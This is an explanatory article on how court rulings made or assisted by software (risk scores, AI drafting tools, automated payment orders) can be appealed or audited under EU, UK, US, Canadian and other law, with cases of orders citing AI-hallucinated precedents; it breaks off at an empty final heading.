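# Appeals and audits of court decisions made or assisted by algorithms

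## What is an algorithmic judicial decision, and how can one be checked?

An algorithmic judicial decision is a court decision that software makes or helps a judge make. The software may be a set of coded rules that works out the interest on a debt, or a statistical model that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It may also be a large language model, a program that is trained on vast amounts of text and can summarise and write documents.

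An AI-assisted ruling is a decision that a human judge signs after using software to score, research, summarise or draft. An automated ruling is a legally binding decision that software issues without a person deciding the individual case. Nearly all systems in use in late 2026 produce AI-assisted rulings. Automated rulings exist mainly for small, undisputed debts.

There are two main ways to check either kind of decision. The losing party can appeal, which puts one case before a higher court, or someone can audit the system by examining many of its decisions, whether or not anybody has complained. Both methods can miss a defect that affects only a few unusual cases.

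Software can assist with a court decision or make it alone. The systems that courts use, or that judges and scholars discuss, fall into four levels of increasing automation: a risk score that a judge sees, a draft that a judge edits, an order that takes effect unless someone objects, and a contested case that software decides alone.

### Risk scores

A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. The judge sees it with the rest of the file when deciding on bail or a sentence, and may give it great weight or none. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American criminal justice. CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation in California, cites an analysis which found that COMPAS labelled Black people as likely to reoffend more often than white people with similar records.

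*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of court technology in Brazil, China and the United States, classes scores of this kind as predictive AI, or software that looks for patterns in past cases to forecast new ones. It attributes American courts' caution about AI partly to early trouble with risk assessment. Brazil has gone further and forbids its courts to predict reoffending from personality traits.

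### Drafts that a judge edits

Generative AI offers judges a different kind of help by producing text. The company Learned Hand combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into a product it markets as an AI clerk for judges. Shlomo Klapper, a former federal law clerk, started the company in 2024. Its largest pilot, at the Los Angeles County Superior Court, began in February 2026 and runs into early 2027 under a contract worth roughly $314,000.

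The *Los Angeles Times*, in *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, reported that half a dozen civil judges have access to the software. It summarizes hundreds of pages of motions (formal requests for a ruling) and can draft a tentative ruling that imitates samples of the judge's writing. Typical uses include motions for summary judgment, which ask the court to decide a claim without a trial, and requests to approve class-action settlements. The court requires judges to review and edit a draft before adopting it. Klapper says a feature called Deep Verify checks every sentence of a draft order against the case law it cites and gives the judge links to the sources. The company also tests for bias and accuracy, but it had not published any results when CalMatters reported on the pilot.

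Accounts differ on how far the trial has gone. The *Los Angeles Times* described judges who had started using the tool. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that testing covers only motions already decided, away from live cases, and that the court was "several months, if not years" from deploying such a tool. The contract does allow tests on live cases, and the court would not say whether the parties know about the testing. Unlike a test on decided motions, a test on a live case might give a litigant something new to challenge without the litigant knowing it.

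The contract also includes a plan to test the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions. The criminal motions in the plan are motions to suppress, which ask a judge to keep evidence out of a trial, and motions for post-conviction relief, in which a convicted person asks the court to reopen the case. The criminal courts are not using the software. A judge who attended a luncheon in March said two senior judges told colleagues there that the software could one day draft tentative decisions on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. Klapper and the court's executive officer denied any such plan, though a spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits it.

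Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objects that judges who see a draft before forming a view will lean towards it. Klapper answers that people can test a machine for bias more readily than they can test a judge, though he does not claim that his software is free of bias.

Other courts use the same product for different work. Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement, and the court's civil and probate attorneys mostly use the tool to write research memos for judges. The Michigan Supreme Court signed a contract in August 2025 after a pilot. According to Learned Hand (2025), users in the pilot compared the tool's output with the court's own work on past cases. Michigan uses it on civil and criminal applications for permission to appeal. Klapper puts the total at ten states. In Learned Hand's announcement of the Los Angeles trial, the presiding judge, Sergio Tapia, stressed that judges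 make the final decisions, so these are all AI-assisted rulings.

The pattern is similar outside the United States. On 28 July 2026 the United Arab Emirates launched a platform that analyses case files, helps to draft documents and makes recommendations to judges. Abu Dhabi planned to begin the first stage in September, extend the system across its courts over 18 months and require people to check its output, as the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua reported in *В Абу-Дабі створюють першу у світі судову платформу зі штучним інтелектом*.

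Kazakhstan has come closer to full automation. A paper hosted by Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, describes a procedure that Kazakh courts have used since August 2024 for administrative offences in which nobody contests the evidence. The system automatically turns the official record of the offence into a draft ruling for a judge to sign, and the judge may contribute nothing more than the signature. Some of these cases are traffic accidents in which the people involved need a ruling only to make an insurance claim.

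### Orders that take effect unless someone objects

An order for payment is a court order to pay a debt, based on the creditor's account of the claim and issued without a hearing. A debtor who disputes the claim can object, and a court must then decide the case in the ordinary way. The procedure closely resembles a default judgment, which a court gives because the defendant did not respond.

Estonia has automated much of this work. *Estonia* (Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, 2026) describes a procedure for money claims of up to €8,000. The creditor applies through the national e-File system, and a single department of the Pärnu County Court handles the application. Algorithms prepare the order from information the parties supply, and the system issues it automatically. The order can be enforced like a judgment. People still decide whether the court has jurisdiction and whether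 the documents have properly reached the debtor.

That last task matters because a debtor who never received the papers cannot object, and the software cannot distinguish that silence from consent. The official description identifies the procedure to the parties as expedited but does not expressly mention that the first decision is semi-automatic. In 2022 the Estonian Ministry of Justice said the payment order department accounted for around half of all civil cases.

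Villu Kõve, Estonia's chief justice, suggested in 2020 that AI might handle some standard matters from beginning to end where the law leaves no discretion, with people involved only in disputes or appeals. Under that design, a challenge would be the first time a person considers the case.

### Contested cases decided by software alone

No court is publicly known to let software decide contested cases by itself. The Estonian "robot judge" for small claims, the most cited example, never existed.

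The story began with an article in *Wired* on 25 March 2019. The World Economic Forum repeated it in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019), and it soon appeared in law reviews. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, opened by describing an Estonian team that was designing an AI to rule on claims of €7,000 or less, subject to appeal to a human judge.

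On 16 February 2022, the Estonian Ministry of Justice published *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, which called the *Wired* article misleading and denied that the public sector had ever had such a project "or even an ambition". The public sector did plan to automate orders for payment, and it had two machine-learning projects, one to transcribe hearings and one to remove personal details from judgments. An automatic payment order is easy to confuse with a robot judge for small claims because both deal with modest sums, but the payment order depends on nobody contesting the claim.

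Other systems are weaker examples of algorithmic judicial decision-making than their names suggest. Ferrari and colleagues mention regional "robojudges" in China, but they list them alongside self-service mediation and prediction bots. They summarize Chinese practice as finding similar cases, drafting judgments and offering automated options to the public. The American Arbitration Association has offered an AI-led process for private arbitration since November 2025, but a human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the decision, as Brodies explains in *Could AI Adjudicators Become A Reality?* (2026).

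Fully automated judging has serious supporters. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then head of civil justice in England and Wales, predicted in a speech in Edinburgh on 30 April 2026 that programs would decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges. He expected courts to use them at first only with the parties' agreement, and that agreement to become automatic once people saw how much time and money the programs saved (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). By August he was stressing the need for consent more than his prediction. Sinha (2026) reported in *UK judge says AI will decide cases but warns Australia* that he told an audience in Sydney that lawyers and judges must resist autonomous machine decisions made without the parties' fully informed consent.

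Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, believes software can manage information but should never take over the human role of judging, according to the Scottish Legal News article *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

Official policy in England and Wales is currently consistent with Sumption's view. On 9 October 2026 the judiciary published a position statement from Sir Colin Birss, its lead judge for artificial intelligence and the next Master of the Rolls. He wrote that AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case", as quoted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output in judicial work.

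Outsiders can't easily check whether judges follow such a rule, because a signed ruling looks the same however the judge reached it. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant in Nevada claimed that a state judge had handed his whole case to AI. A federal court dismissed his lawsuit against her because of judicial immunity, without deciding whether the claim was true. Tom's Hardware noted in *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* that he could still appeal in the state courts, seek other legal remedies or file a disciplinary complaint.

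### Appeals, audits and the other checks

An appeal is a party's request that a higher body correct a decision in their own case. A higher court usually works from the record of the first hearing and does not hear the witnesses again. How closely it examines the first decision depends on the standard of review, which is how much the court must defer to that decision.

American appellate courts review most questions of law de novo, which means they decide the question afresh without deferring to the trial judge. They defer much more to a trial judge's findings of fact, which they generally overturn only for clear error, and to discretionary choices, which they overturn only for abuse of discretion. So a defendant who thinks a faulty risk score lengthened a sentence may have to show that no reasonable judge could have imposed it, not just that another judge would have been more lenient.

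A party can also ask for reconsideration, in which the same court looks again at its decision. This is quick and cheap, and it suits obvious mistakes or misplaced documents. Judicial review, in the sense common in Britain, is a court's examination of whether a public body acted lawfully and followed a fair procedure. The court does not normally substitute its own view of the merits for the body's. Judicial review can matter when a complaint concerns an authority's decision to adopt software, and not only the software's output in one case.

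All of these begin with a complaint. An audit checks many decisions, or the system that made them, without needing a party to complain. An auditor might decide a sample of closed cases again, run invented cases through the software, or read its code. The Michigan pilot, which included a comparison with past work, was a modest audit done before the court signed its contract.

Suppose a court's software issues 10,000 payment orders a year, and a coding mistake adds a month's interest to the 400 debts that arise from instalment contracts. One debtor notices, appeals and wins, and the higher court takes €12 off what she owes. The judgment settles the matter only between her and her creditor, so the other 399 debtors still owe too much. The software will keep making the same mistake unless somebody traces the €12 back to the code.

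Now suppose an auditor recalculates the interest on 200 orders picked at random. About eight should be wrong, all of them involving instalments. That pattern points to the faulty line of code, which the court can then repair for every future case.

The roles of appeals and audits overlap somewhat. A higher court may set a general rule on when interest starts to run, which lower courts must then follow in their software as well as in their judgments. But an audit does not get anyone a refund, and the orders against the 399 debtors remain binding until a court changes them.

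### Three kinds of error

How well each check works depends on the kind of error. A one-off mistake, such as a clerk typing 51 days instead of 15, affects a single decision and has no recurring cause. Appeal or reconsideration works well for such a mistake, provided the party notices it. An audit of a sample of decisions would probably miss it, and even if the audit found it, there would be no underlying fault in the system to fix.

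A systematic error has one cause and affects many cases, like the extra month on instalment contracts. Human judges make systematic errors too, but judges differ, so a litigant in the next courtroom may not be affected. A program that serves a whole court makes the same mistake in every case that fits the pattern, and an audit is good at finding such mistakes.

A rare flaw produces wrong results in only a small share of cases, often those with an unusual feature. Crootof describes AI as consistent but "brittle" because it can't step outside its instructions, as a person can, when a situation is new. If, for example, the interest formula fails only when a debtor made a part payment on 29 February, and three of the 10,000 orders involve such a payment, an auditor's sample of 200 will most likely include none of them. The three debtors may not check the sum, and if one does appeal, the higher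 court will see what looks like a one-off mistake, correct it and close the file.

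## Who has a legal right to challenge an automated or AI-assisted ruling?

In almost every legal system, the losing party can bring an ordinary appeal, regardless of how the court reached its decision. Far fewer laws let a party challenge a ruling because a machine made it, even if the result might be right. European Union law comes closest to granting this right, but its exceptions cover much of what courts do. In the United States, the ordinary appeal is the main route.

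### The GDPR's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. An order to pay €3,000 has legal effects, so Article 22 covers an automated ruling that orders an individual to pay that sum. It does not cover the same ruling against a company, because the GDPR protects only human beings.

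An automated decision is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards. Courts will usually need a national law, since few debtors consent to an order against them. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If it rests on a national law, Article 22 leaves the choice of safeguards to that law. In Estonia's payment order procedure, a debtor who objects gets an ordinary court case, which is probably a suitable safeguard.

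A separate 2016 EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers criminal courts. It bans solely automated decisions that harm a person unless a law permits them and provides at least a right to human intervention.

The word "solely" excludes most court uses of software, since a judge signs nearly every ruling. But a signature alone may not be enough human involvement to exclude a ruling. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority to change the result. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on the score in deciding whether to grant a loan.

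A defendant could argue, by analogy with the case against SCHUFA, that a risk score is the real decision if judges follow it almost every time. The defendant's case would be harder to win because a judge hears argument and gives reasons, and because the defendant would need figures on how often judges depart from the score.

### Why regulators cannot supervise a court's judgments

Someone who thinks a bank has broken the GDPR can complain to the national data protection authority, which can investigate and impose a fine. Article 55 removes this power over courts acting in their judicial capacity, to protect judicial independence. An outside regulator that could demand to know how a judge reached a ruling could also put pressure on the judge.

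The exemption that limits data protection authorities' supervision of courts is broad. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the data protection authority could not examine a Dutch court's decision to let journalists see documents from a case, because the exemption covers any use of data whose supervision could influence judges' independence, even indirectly. An authority therefore probably can't check a program that drafts a court's judgments, though it can check the court's payroll system.

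The GDPR still binds the court, so the person can bring a legal action. But a complaint about one court then goes to another, with the usual fees and delay. The GDPR's preamble suggests that countries could let special bodies within the judicial system handle such complaints.

### The AI Act and its delayed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 works more like product-safety law. It places duties on companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems and on the bodies that use them ("deployers"). Annex III lists high-risk uses, including helping judicial authorities to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular set of facts.

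The AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's information service on the Act, lists software that drafts judgments or generates small-claims decisions or orders for payment as examples of high-risk systems. It does not classify a tool that transcribes hearings as high-risk, even though a mistake in the transcript could damage someone's case. A program that sorts new claims by type is exempt from the high-risk rules unless it also recommends whether a claim is admissible. It then loses the exemption even if court staff review the recommendation.

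The AI Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so a program that calculates interest by a fixed formula would probably fall outside the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR could still cover the order it produces.

The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, guard against automation bias and override its output. The court, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties may well prevent errors, but the Act does not invalidate a judgment when someone breaches them, and it creates no new right of appeal.

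Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a litigant can require the deployer of an AI system to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the deployer based the decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the litigant considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. National law may make exceptions, and the article applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, describes the article's scope as limited and notes that Article 6(3) adds further exceptions. An explanation may give a litigant grounds for an appeal, but it does not change the ruling.

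It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, the date given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part, and a court could decide that no system counts as high-risk until they apply. A litigant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

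The wait may be longer for software that courts already use. Under the transitional rule in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies to high-risk systems in service before the start date only on certain conditions. In the version passed in 2024, it applied to them only if their design changed significantly, with a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A court that installs a drafting tool in 2026 and barely changes it might therefore stay outside the rules for years.

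The AI Act also bars the regulators who enforce it from interfering with courts acting judicially. The Omnibus put the Commission's AI Office in sole charge of many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. It made an exception for systems used in the administration of justice, which national authorities still oversee (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). These authorities can investigate a company that sells a drafting tool to courts, but they can't reopen a ruling that a judge made with it.

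### The Council of Europe's guidelines

The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU, oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. In December 2025, its commission on the efficiency of justice, CEPEJ, adopted guidance that offers litigants more than the AI Act does. *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) calls for meaningful access to a human judge and a ban on fully automated judicial decisions. Under the guidelines, AI output should never bind judges, judges should not have to justify departing from it, and the parties should know which elements of a decision AI helped to produce.

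Under the guidelines, countries should also create specific procedures for challenging automated or "AI-influenced" decisions. The state should compensate people harmed by AI errors in court and should not be able to use the technology's complexity as an excuse. Cases that involve children, fundamental rights or the loss of liberty need full human involvement, with AI giving only technical support.

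CEPEJ wants judges to be free to refuse AI suggestions, which is hard to reconcile with its advice that procedural law should determine when the system operates, so that judges need not switch it on. Its guidelines cover only generative AI, so they don't apply to a payment order program that follows coded rules. The guidance already matters because generative AI is common in courts. In an October 2025 survey, 46% of the 33 countries that replied reported using it there.

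The guidelines are not binding, so a litigant cannot sue on them, but the European Convention on Human Rights behind them is binding. Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal, and someone who has exhausted their national appeals can complain to the European Court of Human Rights. It is an open question whether a computer program could be a "tribunal". In a 2020 case about judicial appointments in Iceland, the court held that a tribunal must consist of judges selected on merit. This requirement seems to assume that the judges are human, but the case did not involve software.

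### Italy, the United Kingdom and China

In Italy, Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025, in force since October 2025, reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and making orders. A party who can show that software rather than the judge made one of these decisions can argue that the ruling was unlawful. The article creates no special procedure for this argument, so the party must raise it in an ordinary appeal.

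The United Kingdom loosened its rules in February 2026, when provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone on almost any lawful basis for using personal data, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. When such a decision involves no "meaningful human involvement", they must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

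The British data protection regulator, like its EU counterparts, has no power over courts acting in their judicial capacity. The judiciary's statement that AI must not determine the outcome of a case is policy, which judges could change without Parliament's approval.

China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, issued an opinion on judicial AI in December 2022. It forbids AI to decide cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes, and allows its results to be used only for reference. Judges remain responsible for their decisions. Users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time. But the opinion is an instruction to courts and does not create a separate ground of appeal. A litigant who suspects that software decided the case still has to show that the judgment was wrong under the ordinary rules.

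### Canada and the problem of proof

An older principle of Canadian law could apply to software. If the law gives a decision to a particular official, that official cannot improperly delegate it. Several applicants for visas and work permits have argued that immigration officers broke this rule by relying on Chinook, a government program for processing applications. The government denies that Chinook is AI.

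Applicants who challenge immigration refusals over the use of the software Chinook have had little success. A lawyer's commentary on the legal site Mondaq describes the case of Ms Espinosa Cotacachi, whose work permit application was refused by an officer. She pointed out that the decision came quickly and that her relatives had received nearly identical reasons. The Federal Court replied in 2024 that the family had relied on the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. It found that her claim about Chinook was speculation and that she needed "clear evidence". The court took the same approach in 2025 in *Pjetracaj*, where nothing showed that the officer had used Chinook.

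This is difficult for applicants because the government holds most of the evidence. In *Haghshenas* (2023), the applicant asked how the software had contributed to his refusal. According to Falco's *Decisions made by AI* (2025), the court considered AI irrelevant because an officer had made the decision. An applicant therefore needs clear evidence of delegation but may have no right to the records that could provide it.

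Falco, a Canadian litigator, suggests that applicants could also rely on the doctrine of legitimate expectation, under which a person can sometimes hold an official to a procedure they had reason to expect. They might reasonably expect a human being to consider their case. No court had tested this argument when he wrote in May 2025. Even if it succeeded, the applicant might win a new decision by a human and lose again, because the doctrine protects procedure, not results. All the Chinook cases concern immigration officials, and a court might look harder at a judge who had delegated a trial.

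### The United States and *Phillips v. Parlade*

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR. A party who objects to a judge's use of AI can appeal in the ordinary way, but will normally have to show that the ruling was wrong, since the use of software alone is unlikely to be enough. The right to appeal comes mostly from legislation, because the Supreme Court has long held that the Constitution does not guarantee one. The Constitution does guarantee due process, which includes a neutral judge, and a litigant could argue that the judge must be human.

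Federal appeal judges have begun to comment on judges' use of AI. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, discussed a district judge who had told a newspaper that he used AI in an election case, possibly the one under appeal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI in Judicial* (2026) quotes the court's opinion, which adopted a senator's remark that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". Few judges would disagree, but it is much harder to say when AI assistance becomes a substitute for a judge's own judgment.

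In *Phillips v. Parlade*, T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer who represented himself in a family case in Nevada, tried to sue the judge, Mari Parlade. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Parlade denied five of his motions in one document as frivolous because they lacked the heading "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips said the heading was there, but not in capitals, and concluded that AI had missed it and that the judge had never checked.

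This is weak evidence, because a basic text search or a hurried clerk could make the same mistake. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, adds that no fact in the federal court's decision supports the claim that the judge used AI.

The federal court dismissed the suit with prejudice on 12 August 2026, so Phillips cannot bring it again. American judges have absolute immunity from civil liability for their judicial acts, even malicious ones. The immunity does not cover non-judicial acts or acts that a judge performs in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. Phillips relied on both exceptions, arguing that a judge who delegates all her decision-making performs no judicial act and that her rulings are then clearly outside her jurisdiction.

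The extract in Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial* (2026) shows that the court considered the type of act, not the reasoning behind it. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, and this ruling concerned a case before the judge. Phillips cited no authority for his argument about jurisdiction. The leading precedent, *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), had already protected a judge who approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing, so a claim of careless reliance on software was unlikely to succeed.

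The court did not resolve the claim about Judge Parlade, nor did it decide whether a ruling made entirely by AI is valid, violates due process, or should be overturned on appeal. Law professor Eugene Volokh points out in his Reason article that a litigant can still raise such objections in a state appeal court, for instance by asking for a writ of mandamus, which orders a judge to perform a legal duty.

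Phillips was also a poor plaintiff for a test case. The *Order to Show Cause* (U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, 2025) describes the suit as at least his tenth in federal court over alleged misconduct connected with state courts, and none of the earlier suits had succeeded.

Judicial immunity is sensible because judges who feared being sued by every losing party might rule to avoid trouble. But it also removes a financial reason for judges to check the software's output. The Council of Europe's proposal that the state should pay would compensate victims without exposing judges to lawsuits.

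### People who have no right to appeal

A party who got everything they asked for usually cannot appeal, however bad the court's reasoning. Suppose drafting software generates a fake precedent and a judge relies on it to decide for a tenant. The tenant has no right or reason to appeal, and if the landlord can't afford to, no higher court will review the ruling. In American criminal cases, the rule against double jeopardy stops prosecutors from appealing an acquittal, so some errors can't be corrected even when the losing side has the money to appeal.

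A ruling can also harm people who were never parties to the case. If a risk score is too low and a judge releases a dangerous defendant, a person he then harms cannot appeal against the release. Courts generally hear appeals only from parties, and an outsider needs the court's permission to become one. Article 86 of the AI Act may not help either, since it gives the right to an explanation to a person "subject to a decision".

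Other people have a right to challenge a ruling but can't use it until they learn that the ruling exists. A debtor may first learn of a payment order when money leaves their bank account. In *Peralta v. Heights Medical Center* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a default judgment against someone who had received no notice violated due process, even if they had no defence to the claim. The EU's procedure for cross-border payment orders allows a late review in exceptional cases, such as when the papers did not arrive in time.

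A litigant may also know about a ruling without knowing that software was involved. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* reports a survey in which more than 60% of 112 American federal judges said they had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work. Courts and judges do not always disclose such use, and a litigant who doesn't know about it will not think to raise it on appeal.

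The public has an interest in sound judgments too, but a citizen cannot appeal a stranger's case. The AI Act lets anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach complain to a regulator, which must respect the courts' independence. France has a more direct remedy, which allows the chief prosecutor at its highest civil and criminal court to challenge a mistaken judgment "in the interest of the law" if the parties have not challenged it themselves. If the challenge succeeds, the court corrects the legal point for future cases, but the outcome for the parties stays the same. This could work well for a legal error that software repeats in many judgments, if someone reports the error to the prosecutor.

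### Should everyone have a right to a human judge?

European guidance assumes that people are entitled to a human judge, but legal scholars disagree about whether they are. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defended human judgment in a 2019 article, arguing that it should be "role-reversible", meaning that whoever judges a person should be open to judgment in the same way. A judge who sends someone to prison could, in principle, be tried under the same criminal law, while software could not. This argument holds even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the judge. It is persuasive for a prison sentence but much less so for a ruling on €12 of interest.

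One practical argument for human judges is that they can notice when a case is unusual and stop to think about it. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Wu that judges cannot gamble with technology that people do not fully understand and that is known to hallucinate, or invent things. His objection is to current technology, so it might not apply to better future systems.

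In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq argued against a general right to have a human decide. He considered justifications including accuracy, the chance to take part in the decision and the value of receiving reasons, and concluded that none supports such a right in every case. Human judges also make mistakes, and their reasoning can be hard to see. He preferred a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. Volokh argued in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that people should assess an AI judge by the quality of its opinions, not by how it produces them.

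Delay is another argument against an absolute right to a human decision. A tenant who has to wait two years for a human judge to order the return of a deposit might be better off with a program that decides in a week. If courts are short of judges, such a right could make everyone wait longer, including people who would have accepted the program's decision.

Huq's alternative is weak against rare flaws. A system can be well calibrated across 10,000 cases and still be wrong every time a debtor made a part payment on 29 February. A right to a human judge would help those debtors only if the judge examined the calculation, and in the Kazakh procedure a judge may do nothing except sign.

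A workable rule would probably depend on what is at stake. The Council of Europe's guidelines already favor full human involvement in cases about liberty, and pilots of AI assistance in payment orders and other small, document-based claims. For small debts, a right to a human judge on request would preserve most of the savings from automation, since most debtors never object. Courts would still have to make sure that debtors received the papers and knew they could ask for a judge.

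## What happens on appeal when the decision-maker relied on AI?

Courts have overturned rulings that rested on invented precedents, but they have generally upheld rulings when the losing party could show only that the judge had used AI. Few such cases exist so far, and in two of the best known, the judge withdrew the ruling before any appeal.

Either the court or a lawyer may have used AI. American trial judges often ask the winning side's lawyer to draft an order, which the judge can edit and sign. If the lawyer wrote the draft with a chatbot and nobody checks it, the chatbot's mistakes end up in the court's order.

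### Orders that lawyers drafted in Georgia

Georgia's higher courts have dealt with three orders of this kind, one of them in a divorce case. Sufyan Esaam obtained a divorce from Nimat Shahid in 2022 after giving notice by publication, a method meant for people who cannot be found. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused in an order that cited two nonexistent cases. The Georgia Court of Appeals' *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) notes that the order appeared to be the work of Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, who had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing.

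In her appeal, Shahid pointed out that the order cited fake cases. Lynch did not address this, and 11 of the 15 citations in her own brief were invented or irrelevant. The appeal court vacated (cancelled) the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the maximum. The judges suspected AI but made no finding about who or what had put the fake cases into the order.

Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one an appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The fake cases in the order rebutted that presumption, so Shahid won a new hearing without having to prove that AI had written the order or that real precedents would have favoured her.

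Hannah Payne was sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI to draft the state's briefs and a proposed order denying Payne a new trial, and did not check the citations. In *Payne v. The State* (2026), the Supreme Court of Georgia identified at least nine citations in the signed order to cases that did not exist or did not support the point.

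The justices themselves raised the false citations when they heard Payne's appeal in March 2026, as Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court* reported. Leslie first said she did not believe her draft had contained them, then admitted that she had not verified the AI's citations. According to Law & Crime, the state's draft was 37 pages long and the signed order was 33, so the trial court had evidently edited the draft without removing the false citations.

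In May the Supreme Court vacated the order without ruling on the merits of Payne's appeal. It told the trial court to issue a new order that neither side's lawyers had prepared, and barred Leslie from practising before the Supreme Court for six months. Payne gained only a new decision on the same request, which the trial court could deny again in an order with genuine citations.

The third order, drafted by the plaintiffs' lawyer, favoured three Black former employees of Henry County Schools who had sued for race discrimination. In June 2026, the Court of Appeals criticised the order for relying on at least one hallucinated case, misquoting real cases, ignoring binding Georgia precedent and confusing constitutional claims with employment discrimination (Berman, 2026, *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*).

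The court held that the school district was immune from some of the claims. It also vacated the ruling on the claims under Title VII, the federal law against workplace discrimination, and sent them back for the trial judge to apply the correct legal standards, according to CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations*. The district would probably have won much of this appeal even if every citation had been real. It is unclear who first noticed the invented case.

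A party who notices a fake citation too late may lose the right to object to it. Berman points to an earlier case in which a litigant forfeited the claim that a court had relied on fictional cases. Some trial judges have started to guard against fake citations. The Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2026) applies to proposed orders as well as briefs, but only in one judge's division.

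### Mistakes from the judge's own office

In 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyer then sent him a list of errors in the ruling. Three decisions that Neals had cited in the shareholders' favour had gone the other way. Several quotations did not appear in the cases he had named, and he had attributed others to the company without basis.

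Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, although the company had not asked him to reconsider, as ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reported. By then, shareholders suing another company had cited it. They agreed to withdraw the citation after that company's lawyers pointed out some of the errors.

In the same month, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, withdrew an order after lawyers for the state questioned it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* quotes both judges' explanations. Neals said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his office's rules. Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help with a draft that went out before it had passed the usual checks.

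Neither case set a precedent, because no higher court ruled on the errors. The federal courts' administrative office does not systematically track such withdrawals, so nobody knows how common they are. The Volokh Conspiracy advises litigants to check every unfavourable decision for hallucinations, since this costs less than an appeal.

In South Africa, similar errors did reach a higher court. *FJL v TGO* concerned whether an order to keep two children in their private school should take effect while an appeal was pending. Shortly before the hearing in Johannesburg, the appellant's lawyers gave the court a list of 11 discrepancies in the lower court's judgment, written by an acting judge. One authority, cited five times, did not exist. Some quotations combined passages from several other cases. A librarian and a court researcher confirmed the errors, according to *The right to a human judge*,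 a commentary on the case by the law firm Webber Wentzel.

Judge Opperman agreed with the result in a separate opinion. He called AI the most plausible explanation for the fake authority but did not find that the acting judge had used it. He wrote that he would have found a breach of the constitutional right to a hearing before a court if he had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine". That remark does not bind later courts because the result did not depend on it. Opperman left the acting judge's conduct to the professional authorities because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to respond.

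### Rulings in which nobody disputed the use of AI

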